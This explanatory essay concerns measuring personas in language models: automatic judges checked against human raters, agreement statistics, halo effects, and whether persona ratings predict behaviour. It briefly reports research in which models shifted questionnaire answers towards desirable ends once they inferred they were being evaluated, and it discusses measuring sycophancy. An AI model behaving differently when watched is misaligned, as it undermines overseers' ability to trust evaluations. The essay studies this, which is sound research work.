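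A person's sociability may lead her both to write about parties and to go to them, so her writing is weak evidence of how she behaves elsewhere. Instructing a model to be extroverted can directly make it write about parties, so we need evidence from other tasks to tell whether the instruction changes anything else the model does.

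## Human ratings used to check automatic judges

People read slowly, so researchers who need scores for thousands of texts usually use a language model as an automatic judge. A few people then rate a small sample, and if they mostly agree with the judge, the researchers rely on it for the rest. Unlike the ten readers' ratings of the party story, which were evidence about that story, these ratings have to serve as evidence about thousands of texts that nobody has read.

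Large datasets are difficult to evaluate without automatic judges. *Beyond Discrete Personas* (Pal, Das and Srihari, 2024) describes 418,476 dialogues generated from Reddit users' journal entries and reports strong agreement between human and GPT-4o ratings.

### From a trait description to a trusted score

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to steer it towards a persona, with traits such as evil and sycophancy. An automatic judge scored the model's replies for the trait, and people checked the judge's ratings. Two papers from 2026 adopted the approach and ran their own human checks.

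*Steering at the Source* uses GPT-4.1-mini as its judge. Given a description of the trait and a reply, the model outputs a number from 0 ("trait not present at all") to 100 ("trait strongly present"). The final score is the average of the whole numbers from 0 to 100 among the model's 20 most likely answers, weighted by probability. If 80 has 60% of the weight and 90 has 40%, the score is 84.

| Step | What it leaves untested |
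|---|---|
| Researchers describe the trait to the judge | Whether readers understand the trait in the same way |
| The judge scores every text | Whether readers would notice a difference of ten points |
| Researchers pick a sample for people to rate | Any kind of text, or range of scores, that the sample leaves out |
| People answer a question about the sample | Whether they could also answer the judge's question, if theirs is easier |
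| Researchers calculate agreement | Whether the overall figure hides a trait on which the judge fails |
| The judge scores new models and prompts | Whether it works on text unlike the sample |

### Pairs from the two ends of the scale

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from 17 training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B to find out how early the vectors form. Two people checked the automatic judge by comparing pairs of texts. In each pair, the judge had scored one text below 20 for a trait and the other above 70.

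| Persona | Person 1 agreed with the judge | Person 2 agreed with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 28 of 30 pairs | 29 of 30 |
| Sycophantic | 27 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Impolite | 28 of 30 | 37 of 38 |
| Humorous | 26 of 30 | 79 of 92 |

The Wilson interval for 28 out of 30 is 79% to 98%, so the judge clearly does better than chance on such pairs. Humour was harder, and the second person disagreed with the judge on 13 of 92 pairs, even though the texts in each pair were at least 50 points apart.

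The interval applies only to pairs as far apart as these. Suppose the texts in a typical pair are 70 points apart, and two hypothetical judges would each agree with a reader on 28 of 30 such pairs. Readers can perceive every difference in judge A's scores, however small, and disagree with it only through occasional slips of attention, so agreement does not depend on the gap between the scores. With judge B, the log odds of agreement are proportional to the gap, as in the Bradley-Terry model. At 70 points the odds are 28 to 2, or 14 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 14 is 2.64. At 10 points the log odds are 2.64 × 10/70 = 0.38, which means agreement on 59% of pairs.

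| Gap between the two scores | Agreement with judge A | Agreement with judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 points | 93% | 93% |
| 40 points | 93% | 82% |
| 20 points | 93% | 68% |
| 10 points | 93% | 59% |

A check that uses only extreme pairs can't distinguish between these judges. Yet Moskvoretskii and colleagues built their vectors only from texts that scored above 50 for both the trait and coherence, so the judge's accuracy near the middle of the scale mattered. A text could count as an example of evil with a trait score of 55 but not 45, and the human check included no texts with scores like these.

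The gap in the evidence matters less for the main results, which are changes in the average score of 200 texts. Averaging largely cancels out random errors, and some of the changes were large, such as a rise of 42.5 points in sycophancy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered the model in random directions with the same strength and did not find similar rises, so the judge was not just giving high scores to any text that steering had disturbed.

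The pairs in *Steering at the Source* were also at least 50 points apart. Its three annotators agreed with the judge on 58, 55 and 54 of the 60 trait pairs, or 92.8% overall.

The check omits comparisons needed to interpret some of the paper's own examples. A model with a humorous prompt gave advice on recycling that scored 87.9 for humour and 78.3 for coherence. With some steering, humour rose to 91.2 and coherence fell to 45.6. With more steering, the reply was close to nonsense, scoring 10.7 for coherence but still 86.9 for humour. No annotator compared two texts that both scored above 80, so we don't know whether readers would find the second reply funnier than the first. We also don't know whether they would find the third funny at all, because the trait pairs contained only coherent texts. The researchers' comparison of steering methods, however, depends on how trait scores and coherence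 change together.

### Checks that cover more of the scale

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, checked each quality separately. They compared models' answers to the same request with and without an assigned role, such as "as a data scientist". For each quality, a language model wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions suited to the request. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, answered them, and the share of passes was converted to a score from 1 to 5, so an answer that passed three of four questions scored 4.

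Three people then answered the same questions about 100 pairs of responses, without knowing which response came from the prompt with the role. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and each person.

| Quality | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the assigned persona | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Expert depth | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Avoiding unsupported details | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
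| Suitable tone and genre | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Consistency of style across turns | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| All qualities together | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The judge agreed only weakly with people on style, which the overall figures would have hidden. Ji and colleagues suggest that fidelity is easier to judge because the assigned persona gives everyone a fixed reference, whereas people also disagreed with one another about tone and style. Accordingly, they treated the scores for expert depth as reliable measurements, drew conclusions only about the direction of the effect on unsupported details, and used the tone and style scores only for description.

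Because a model wrote the questions, the check shows that people and the judge apply the same checklist in similar ways, but not that the checklist captures what readers mean by staying in role. Good agreement on individual questions was also not enough to settle small differences between prompts. Kappa for factual correctness was between 0.69 and 0.80, but when Ji and colleagues had other models rescore 200 pairs, the effect of adding a role ranged from +0.08 points with the original judge to −0.15 with Claude Opus 4.8. A study with only one of these judges could have reported either a slight gain or a slight loss in accuracy from adding a role.

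In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models play patients, students and chat partners. Thirty people rated excerpts from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent), but the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, could only answer yes or no. The researchers therefore counted human ratings of 4 or more as consistent and the rest as inconsistent. Under this rule, a 3 and a 4 count as complete disagreement and a 4 and a 6 as complete agreement, so the comparison tests the judge only at the cutoff between 3 and 4.

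The paper's tables give an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 between the judge and people, and 0.30 among people, while its main text gives 0.40 and 0.06. In both versions the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, but the discrepancy makes it hard to know how strong either kind of agreement was.

One published transcript shows a problem that kappa can't detect. A simulated student who was supposed to connect ideas from different subjects asked five questions linking Homer to Greek tragedy and philosophy. In its explanations, the judge described all five as fitting the persona, yet the student's consistency score was only 0.4. This is probably because three of the explanations ended in "YES", which the software seems to have read as "yes, this contradicts the persona". Abdulhai and colleagues used these scores as rewards for further training, so such mistakes could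 affect the trained model as well as the measurement.

Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026), in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, tested their judge on unusual conversations with a chatbot that plays clients for trainee counsellors to practise on. Three people and a GPT-4 model from early 2024 labelled 164 of the chatbot's replies as fitting the client's persona, fitting moderately or not fitting. In 54 of the test cases, the counsellor did something unexpected, such as being rude or asking what the longest river in the world is.

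GPT-4 rejected 40 replies, while the three people rejected 2, 4 and 14. More than 65% of the replies GPT-4 rejected came after an unexpected message, and it usually gave the counsellor's behaviour as the reason, although its task was to rate the client. In an earlier study without such messages, GPT-4 and the human raters largely agreed that more than 89% of replies were coherent and fitted the persona. Testing GPT-4 on ordinary conversations had therefore made it seem more reliable than it was on difficult ones. A newer model might not make this mistake, but researchers would still need to test it on difficult cases to find out.

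Krippendorff's alpha in this study was 0.46 for whether a reply fitted the conversation and only 0.28 for whether it fitted the persona. Rudolph and colleagues don't make clear whether these figures include GPT-4 as a rater. The prevalence problem probably partly explains the low values, since people judged that 80% to 90% of the replies fitted the persona.

### The human ceiling

If people disagree, no automatic judge can agree closely with all of them. Suppose each person's rating combines an impression that all readers share with their own error, and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.36. A judge that reproduced the shared impression perfectly would correlate with one person's ratings at √0.36 = 0.60, and no judge could be expected to do better.

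This ceiling is higher than the agreement between two people because both people's ratings contain personal error, while a perfect judge's scores contain none. An imperfect judge can therefore exceed human agreement too. If its scores correlate at 0.83 with the shared impression, they correlate with one person's ratings at 0.83 × 0.60 = 0.50. That is well above the 0.36 between two people, even though the scores leave nearly a third of the variation in the shared impression unexplained. Abdulhai and colleagues' judge may have agreed with people better than they agreed with one another for the same reason, so the result doesn't show that it was more accurate than a panel of readers.

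The ceiling is higher when researchers compare the judge with the average of several people's ratings. The average rating from ten such people has a reliability of 0.85, and the same imperfect judge would correlate with it at 0.77. One paper could report 0.50 and another 0.77 for equally good judges, so readers need to know how many people's ratings were averaged to produce each human score.

When people barely agree with each other, we learn little about an automatic judge by comparing its ratings with theirs. Ji and colleagues' judge and one annotator had a kappa of 0.06 on consistency of style, which could be due to the judge, the annotator or the question. But a judge can also match human ratings poorly when people agree closely. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small models score 300 answers for general quality from 0 to 100. Scores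 from pairs of people correlated at 0.97 on average, but the models' scores correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34.

### Correlation and the use of the scale

An automatic judge and a group of readers can rank texts in the same order and still give very different match rates if one is more lenient than the other. Tiwari's two judges ranked the answers differently from people and also scored them higher, by an average of 23 points for one judge and 9.5 points for the other.

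Nagao and colleagues measured both kinds of difference by having a second language model, o3-mini, rescore their English dialogues. They correlated the two judges' scores for individual dialogues and compared the judges' average scores for each of 54 combinations of trait, role and style. The last column shows the typical (root mean square) difference between those averages on the five-point scale.

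| Trait | Correlation | Typical difference in averages |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.28 |

Extraversion had the second-highest correlation but the largest difference in averages, more than half a point. Agreeableness had the lowest correlation, but its averages were close. Perhaps most of the dialogues sounded about equally agreeable, which would leave little variation for the judges to agree on. Going by correlation alone, agreeableness would wrongly appear to be the trait whose scores depended most on the choice of judge.

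### When people and models use the same cues

Nagao and colleagues write that this agreement between models does not establish that the scores "are equivalent to human judgments of personality expression". Their caution is justified, because two models that learned from similar text may associate the same words with a trait, and their agreement could come from associations that human readers don't share.

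Human agreement with the judge would answer that objection, but it wouldn't show whether the text expresses the trait or only its surface cues. If the people and the language models in Courtis and Hu's study both identified conscientious posts by their words about work, their agreement shows only that both associate such words with conscientiousness.

An example from Moskvoretskii and colleagues raises the same doubt. The model had to continue a sentence about Alex, whose manager asks whether a new process is an improvement "when it clearly wasn't". A sycophantic Alex would praise the process. In the steered continuation, Alex "would be told that it was", and his clients smile at him and love him. The judge scored this text 79.2 for sycophancy, although Alex flatters nobody. A reader choosing between it and a neutral text might well pick it too, because it is full of approval, and the pair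 would then count as a success for the judge.

### What automatic judges do well

Automatic judges make some studies possible that human raters could not. Abdulhai and colleagues scored about 39,000 lines of dialogue. Their human raters earned $12 an hour and took 30 to 45 minutes to rate 75 excerpts, or about half a minute each. At that pace, one person would need about 325 hours to rate every line once, at a cost of about $3,900. Three ratings per line would triple the cost, and the researchers would have to pay again for every new version of the model. Training would also have to pause each round while people rated the new output.

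Automatic judges also give repeatable scores. Tiwari had each judge score every answer three times, and the three scores were identical for 97.3% of answers with one judge and 92.3% with the other. People get tired and change their standards over a long session, while a fixed model with fixed instructions can apply the same standard throughout. Repeatability makes it easier to compare two prompts fairly, but the low correlations with human ratings in the same study show that repeatable scores aren't necessarily good ones.

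On some tasks, automatic judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In Ji and colleagues' study, the judge's overall kappa with the three annotators was between 0.60 and 0.70, compared with 0.62 among the annotators. Nagao and colleagues also cite Wright and colleagues (2026), in which models' judgements of personality matched human judgements at least as closely as ratings by people who knew the person did. Nagao and colleagues note that this study concerned self-reported personality, whereas their own judge rates traits expressed in dialogue.

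### Using the human sample to correct the judge

Researchers can get more from a human sample than a verdict on whether to trust the judge. Suppose a judge finds the target trait in 700 of 1,000 texts. The researchers draw 100 texts at random from those 700 and another 100 from the remaining 300, so that the sample includes borderline scores as well as extreme ones. Readers find the trait in 85 texts from the first group and 20 from the second. The corrected match rate is

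0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.655

or about 66% instead of 70%. The 95% interval is roughly 60% to 71%, if we treat the readers' verdicts as fixed.

By the same calculation, readers would have had to rate about 294 randomly chosen texts to get an interval this narrow without the judge, about 94 more than they did with it. A more accurate judge would save more ratings. Researchers who compare two prompts need a separate sample of human ratings for each, because the judge may overrate one prompt's style of writing more than the other's.

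## Whether a high match rate is evidence of a trait

Suppose a developer has a strong result. Readers match 85% of the stories from her extroverted persona to the target, compared with 50% when the same model writes without a persona. The readers did not know the target, and the interval around the 85% is narrow. She concludes that the persona has made the model extroverted. Her argument has four premises:

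1. The ratings are reliable.
2. The readers responded to extraversion and not to something correlated with it.
3. The stories represent how the model behaves with the persona in place.
4. Behaving in this way consistently is what being extroverted means.

The conclusion follows if all four are true. If only the first two are true, she still knows that the stories convey extraversion, which may be all she needs. The match rate can't support the last two, because it comes entirely from stories.

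### Reliability among similar texts

Developers can usually make average ratings reliable by recruiting more readers. But reliability depends on the texts as well as the readers. A single reader's reliability is T / (T + E), where T is the variance between texts and E is the variance among ratings of the same text, so it falls when the texts vary less. Suppose E is 1.0 and a study mixes very extroverted stories with very introverted ones, giving a T of 1.5. The reliability is then 0.60. Among the extroverted stories alone, T might be only 0.2, and the same reader's reliability would be 0.17.

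So the developer's readers may be unable to tell which of two extroverted stories is more extroverted. This doesn't undermine her argument, because she claims only that stories with the persona differ from stories without it, and her readers can see that difference. This limitation would matter if she used the same ratings to choose between ten similar prompts.

### A good impression instead of a trait

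Extraversion is a construct, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what people say and do. Construct validity, an idea the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955, is the extent to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Because researchers can't check a personality test against the trait itself, the evidence has to come from how the test correlates with other measures.

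In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod table, which shows how measures of at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, correlate with one another. A test has convergent validity if it correlates with other methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it doesn't correlate too closely with measures of other traits. Criterion validity is the test's correlation with an outside standard, such as what a model does in a task.

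Suppose a developer builds 100 chatbots, instructing half to be conscientious and half to be careless, and giving none any instruction about agreeableness. Readers rate each chatbot's conscientiousness and agreeableness from its stories. The chatbots then work in a simulated office, where software records the share of deadlines each one meets, as a measure of conscientiousness, and the share of colleagues' requests for help it accepts, as a measure of agreeableness. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations.

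| | Rated conscientiousness | Rated agreeableness | Deadlines kept | Requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated conscientiousness | (0.90) | | | |
| Rated agreeableness | 0.72 | (0.90) | | |
| Deadlines kept | 0.10 | 0.10 | (0.85) | |
| Requests accepted | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | (0.85) |

The ratings are very reliable, and about 80% of the chatbots fall on the intended side of the scale for conscientiousness. But rated conscientiousness correlates at only 0.10 with keeping deadlines, so the ratings barely converge with the behavioral measure. The ratings don't discriminate between the traits either, since ratings of different traits correlate at 0.72 and rated agreeableness predicts keeping deadlines as well as rated conscientiousness does.

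A halo effect from a general good impression would explain this pattern. Suppose the instruction to be conscientious makes a chatbot write neatly and politely. Suppose also that the instruction correlates at 0.75 with how good an impression the text makes, and that the conscientiousness and agreeableness ratings each correlate at 0.85 with that impression. If nothing else connects these variables, the two ratings correlate at 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, and the instruction correlates with either rating at 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.64. With normally distributed ratings in each half, a correlation of 0.64 puts about 80% of the chatbots on the right side of the midpoint. The developer would get the same 80% if she used the agreeableness ratings to decide which chatbots were conscientious.

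Agreeableness and conscientiousness overlap in real people, so some correlation between the two ratings is accurate. A person who keeps her promises, for example, is both considerate and careful. This overlap could explain a modest correlation, but not why agreeableness ratings identify the conscientious chatbots as well as conscientiousness ratings do. To investigate, the developer can add personas that have one trait without the other, such as a rude man who never misses a deadline. If readers still rate him high on conscientiousness, they are not just rating how much they like him. Masking trait words would not replace this test, because politeness can show in every sentence.

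### A study of 500 chatbots

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, created 500 chatbots with GPT-4o and compared the personality each one reported in questionnaires with the personality a user perceived. In the August 2025 revision of the paper, which first appeared in November 2024, each chatbot's prompt contained five adjectives from one end of one Big Five trait, strengthened with "extremely", and did not specify the other four traits. Zou and colleagues made the 500 chatbots by combining ten sets of adjectives for each end of each trait with five tasks: a job interview, public service work, social support, travel planning and guided learning.

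Each of 500 participants did one task with one chatbot. Conversations averaged eight or nine turns. Participants then rated the chatbot's personality on a 15-item Big Five questionnaire and completed another questionnaire about the experience. The table gives the average perceived trait score, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the correlation between the chatbots' self-reports and users' perceptions. The averages for chatbots with no instruction about a trait are calculated from the overall averages in the paper.

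| Trait | Instruction to be high | No instruction about this trait | Instruction to be low | Self-report and perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 3.74 | 3.27 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 4.11 | 4.03 | 1.69 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.15 | 4.01 | 3.54 | 0.25 |
| Neuroticism | 2.76 | 1.97 | 1.79 | 0.33 |
| Openness | 3.75 | 3.21 | 3.27 | 0.23 |

For agreeableness, almost the whole effect came from chatbots instructed to be low in the trait. Those instructed to be extremely agreeable seemed hardly more agreeable than those with no instruction. A study that tested only agreeable personas would have found a high match rate and attributed it to the prompt, even though GPT-4o is agreeable anyway. Neuroticism had the opposite problem, because even chatbots instructed to be extremely neurotic averaged below the midpoint of 3, so most would probably count as misses. Zou and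 colleagues suggest that the model may suppress anxious traits while it carries out a task.

The effect of an instruction also depended on the task. Assigned conscientiousness made a clear difference in travel planning (4.60 against 3.20) but not in social support (3.93 against 3.97, p = 0.942). The gap was just as small in guided learning (4.20 against 4.17), but the paper gives a p-value of 0.093 there, which is far too low for such close averages from ten chatbots each and may be a misprint. Users may have had little to judge conscientiousness by in social support, because it gives a chatbot few occasions to be organised, whereas travel planning involves getting dates right and checking bookings.

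Self-report scores from three questionnaires correlated with one another at 0.85 or more on average, but they predicted users' perceptions poorly, except on agreeableness.

Some of that gap may come from the users. One person's rating can be very noisy, and each chatbot had only one rater, so agreement between users can't be calculated. Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of how noisy the ratings are. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 80% of the conversations and had it predict users' ratings of the chatbots in the rest. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.77 for agreeableness and 0.52 for conscientiousness.

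A prediction can't be expected to correlate with a rating at more than the square root of the rating's reliability. The reliability of a single user's ratings was therefore probably at least 0.77² = 0.59 for agreeableness and 0.52² = 0.27 for conscientiousness. If the reliability for conscientiousness was no higher than 0.27, even a perfect self-report would correlate with perceived conscientiousness at only 0.52, about twice the observed correlation of 0.25. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on about 100 conversations. The fine-tuned model also saw the users' own messages, which may have revealed how much each user was enjoying the chat.

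Perceived traits correlated much more strongly with user experience than self-reported traits did. In travel planning, user experience correlated at 0.76 with perceived conscientiousness and 0.71 with perceived agreeableness. The highest correlation for any self-reported trait in any task was 0.19. But the same person rated both the chatbot's personality and the experience, one after the other. A user who enjoyed planning her trip may have rated everything about the chatbot highly, and this halo effect could produce a high correlation by itself. Or the chatbot may have planned the trip well, which would please her and make it seem conscientious. If a second person rated the chatbot's personality from the transcript, the user's mood could not directly affect that rating.

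Users' ratings of perceived agreeableness and perceived conscientiousness were also correlated, at 0.56, although no chatbot had an instruction about both. Users may have shown a halo effect, GPT-4o may tend to express good qualities together, or both. The chatbots' self-reports of the same two traits, which involved no users, correlated at between 0.56 and 0.64. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires designed for people, where a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models. If a persona prompt mostly moves a model along one broad dimension from unpleasant to pleasant, readers who perceive several good traits are reading the text correctly, but the developer has not produced the specific trait she wanted.

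### From stories to other behaviour

When a model with an extroverted persona writes about a party, it is doing what it was most directly prompted to do. Critics doubt that such a story shows much about how the model behaves in tasks that don't call for a display of character. Most of their evidence compares behaviour with questionnaire answers rather than stories, so it bears on persona ratings only indirectly.

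Han and colleagues, whose agreeable personas barely changed sycophancy, also gave models a persona with strong self-control. The models then played a card game in which turning over more cards can bring larger rewards but also penalties. With each of three wordings of the persona, the models reported more self-control, but their risk-taking did not change detectably. The sycophancy result varied more than the near-zero coefficient suggests, with coefficients from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three wordings. At least one of these was statistically significant, so some persona prompts may affect behaviour a little.

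The questionnaires could be at fault. Big Five items are deliberately general, and even in people a trait's correlation with a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about specific behaviours as well, with items such as "I intend to flip cards carefully". The models answered the questions and did the task either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The table gives the correlation between the models' answers and what they did.

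| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence in an answer | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Specific questions predicted behaviour much better than Big Five questionnaires, whose best correlations with behaviour on these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07 even when the questionnaire and task shared a conversation. But the link for sycophancy disappeared when the model couldn't see its earlier answers. Between the setups with and without those answers visible, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.59, but their sycophancy correlated at −0.02. The earlier answers had apparently changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues then gave the models 30 character descriptions. This generally made self-descriptions more stable across conversations, but none of the nine models that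 had shown no link between self-description and behaviour across conversations developed one.

A persona study would have the same flaw if the model wrote its story and did its behavioural task in one conversation. A model that has just written about a party might greet its simulated colleagues warmly because the story is still in its context.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) took 104 real questions from sources including chatbot users and advice columns, each with five ready-made replies, and calculated how likely eight open models were to produce each reply. Ratings by 681 people had already linked many of the replies to particular traits and values. A long and a short Big Five questionnaire ranked a model's traits in much the same order (an average rank correlation of 0.77), but the long questionnaire and the reply probabilities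 did not (0.26).

Song and colleagues traced part of the questionnaires' consistency to their wording. The item "is talkative" practically names the trait it measures, so a model can recognise the trait and answer to match. They replaced it with a description of someone who is still chatting when everyone else has nothing left to say. After they reworded all 44 items in a similar way, the trait an item belonged to explained 24% of the variation in models' answers, down from 49%. Obvious wording may also lead models to give flattering answers. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes earlier research in which models' Big Five answers moved towards the desirable end once the models could infer that they were being evaluated. A persona prompt is an even plainer cue because it states which trait to display.

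Models' questionnaire answers still differed from the likelihoods they assigned to ready-made replies when the models were given personas. Song and colleagues asked models to answer as, for example, an elderly person or someone on the political left. On the longer of two questionnaires about values, the answers moved in roughly the directions that a European survey found for real groups (an average cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 no relation). The likelihoods of the ready-made replies also moved, but in directions unrelated to the survey (−0.03). The likelihood method is also limited because it scores replies that other people or models wrote, and may miss what a model would say in its own words.

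Wigler, Tsfasman and Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, offer the best reply to these results. They point out that Han and colleagues described each persona in a single sentence and used tasks that personality predicts only weakly even in people. Richer prompts might do better. Wigler and colleagues started from the questionnaire scores of 290 real people. One model turned each person's scores into a description of about 1,000 words, another answered a 24-part life-story interview as that person, and a third estimated the person's traits from the interview alone.

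The estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.75 on average, about 85% of the correlation between people's scores when they take the same kind of questionnaire twice. Other models matched interviews to personality descriptions, with biographical details removed, and picked the right one out of five 79% of the time. A detailed profile therefore leaves signs in the text that models can detect. But models did all the scoring, so we don't know how well human readers would have done.

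Wigler and colleagues also compared ten features of the interviews, such as warmth and vulnerability, with the same features of the real people's recorded conversations. Nine were correlated, with coefficients between 0.13 and 0.27. This suggests that the stories resembled the people behind the profiles, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in another task. The descriptions also included biographical facts from transcripts of the participants' conversations, so part of the resemblance may have come from those facts rather than the personality scores. A 1,000-word persona might change behaviour where a one-sentence persona does not, but the experiment did not test this.

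Another reply is that the critics have mostly shown a weakness in self-reports, which readers' ratings may not share. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) found that human judgements of an agent were matched better by ratings from other language models that had interacted with it, for example as its friend or coworker, than by the agent's own answers. In the study by Contreras, models that people rated as more verbose did write longer replies (a correlation of 0.44), whereas models' own descriptions of their verbosity hardly predicted length (0.12). The correlation with length gives the human ratings some criterion validity. But the word counts came from the same set of replies that people had sampled for their ratings, so we still don't know whether a rating of one kind of text predicts behaviour in another kind of task.

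### What counts as having the trait

Even if the extroverted persona passes every behavioural test, a critic could still say that the model is only acting. Extraversion in people includes enjoying company, and Han and colleagues write that models lack intrinsic goals and motivations. The developer can accept this and still predict whether the model will start conversations in a simulated office, because she needs to know only that it does so in many different settings. While an actor stays in character, both at work and at home, he is as predictable as someone who really has that character.

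It would also be unfair to expect the model to be sociable every time. Wigler and colleagues cite a theory that treats a trait as a distribution of states, so an extrovert can have quiet evenings as long as sociable ones are more common. A single task, such as one party story or one card game, is therefore too weak a test to establish the trait or rule it out. Suppose that sociable acts in any two situations correlate at 0.10. One act then correlates with the underlying tendency at √0.10 = 0.32. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 20 acts has a reliability of 0.69, so it correlates with the tendency at √0.69 = 0.83.

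Averaging helps only if the model has a stable tendency. Kocielnik and colleagues' sycophancy result is stronger evidence against a trait than a single null result, because the behaviour changed with the content of the conversation while the task stayed the same. If a model is sociable only when its recent messages are about parties, averaging over hundreds of such conversations would not predict how sociable it is in an office setting.

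### Two uses for the same ratings

Developers of a companion chatbot or a game character may not care whether it has a disposition. If they want users to find the character warm, ratings measure that directly. Zou and colleagues take this view, writing that the purpose of giving a chatbot a personality is to improve the user's experience. Developers should still collect the ratings in conversations like those users will have with the product, since a character that seems conscientious while planning a trip may not seem so while comforting someone.

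Halo effects also matter to anyone who plans to act on the ratings of a particular trait. Suppose users rate a chatbot low on conscientiousness because they find it cold. Rewriting the prompt to stress punctuality would probably not raise the score, but a friendlier greeting might.

A research group that uses personas to simulate employees, or a company that wants a cautious agent to handle its files, needs evidence of how the model behaves. A story the model writes about a careful archivist is poor evidence that it will back up a folder before deleting it. The direct test is to give the model folders to delete and use software to check whether it backs them up first. This can also take less work than collecting ratings, because nobody has to read an 800-word story.

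Much of the public disagreement about personality in language models may come from mixing up these two uses. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), about a study of 18 models, says chatbots' personality "can be reliably tested and precisely shaped". Han and colleagues call this personality an illusion. Both could be right if developers can precisely shape how a model describes itself and how it sounds, but have much less control over what it does.

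### A test of sound against conduct

To test whether a persona changes more than how a model sounds, researchers could give the same model four prompts. The first contains no persona, and the second says "You are a conscientious person". The third tells the model to write the way a conscientious person would but to work as usual. The fourth tells it to write as usual but to check its work and finish everything it agreed to do.

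Readers who don't know the prompts rate stories written under each one. In separate conversations, the model does tasks that never mention personality, such as finding errors in an expense claim or, at the end of a long exchange, sending a summary it promised at the start. Software scores the model's work on these tasks. The researchers choose tasks that the model completes correctly about 60% of the time without a persona, so that there is room for improvement. The table shows two possible outcomes.

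| Prompt | Rated conscientiousness (1–5) | Tasks done properly, if the persona changes only the sound | Tasks done properly, if it also changes conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.6 | 60% | 60% |
| "You are a conscientious person" | 4.4 | 61% | 75% |
| Write carefully, work as usual | 4.4 | 59% | 60% |
| Write as usual, work carefully | 3.7 | 78% | 78% |

The ratings are the same in both outcomes, so the researchers can't use them to determine which one has occurred. The prompt to work carefully shows that the tasks can detect better conduct. Without that prompt, if a persona stayed at 61%, the tasks might just have been too hard for carefulness to help. The prompt to write carefully shows how high the ratings can go when conduct stays the same.

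With about 150 different tasks per prompt, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%. The tasks should vary in kind, because a rise only on the expense claims would reflect a habit limited to those claims. Some should call for agreeableness, such as helping a colleague at some cost to the model's own work. If the conscientious persona improved performance on those just as much, it would have made the model better behaved in general, not specifically more conscientious.

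Researchers can't tell from one persona whether match rates predict conduct. They would need to correlate the two across many personas of varying quality, each with a match rate from readers and a separate conduct score. With 30 personas and a correlation of 0.40, the 95% interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.66, so match rates could be almost useless or quite informative. With 100 personas and the same correlation, the interval would narrow to about 0.22 to 0.55.
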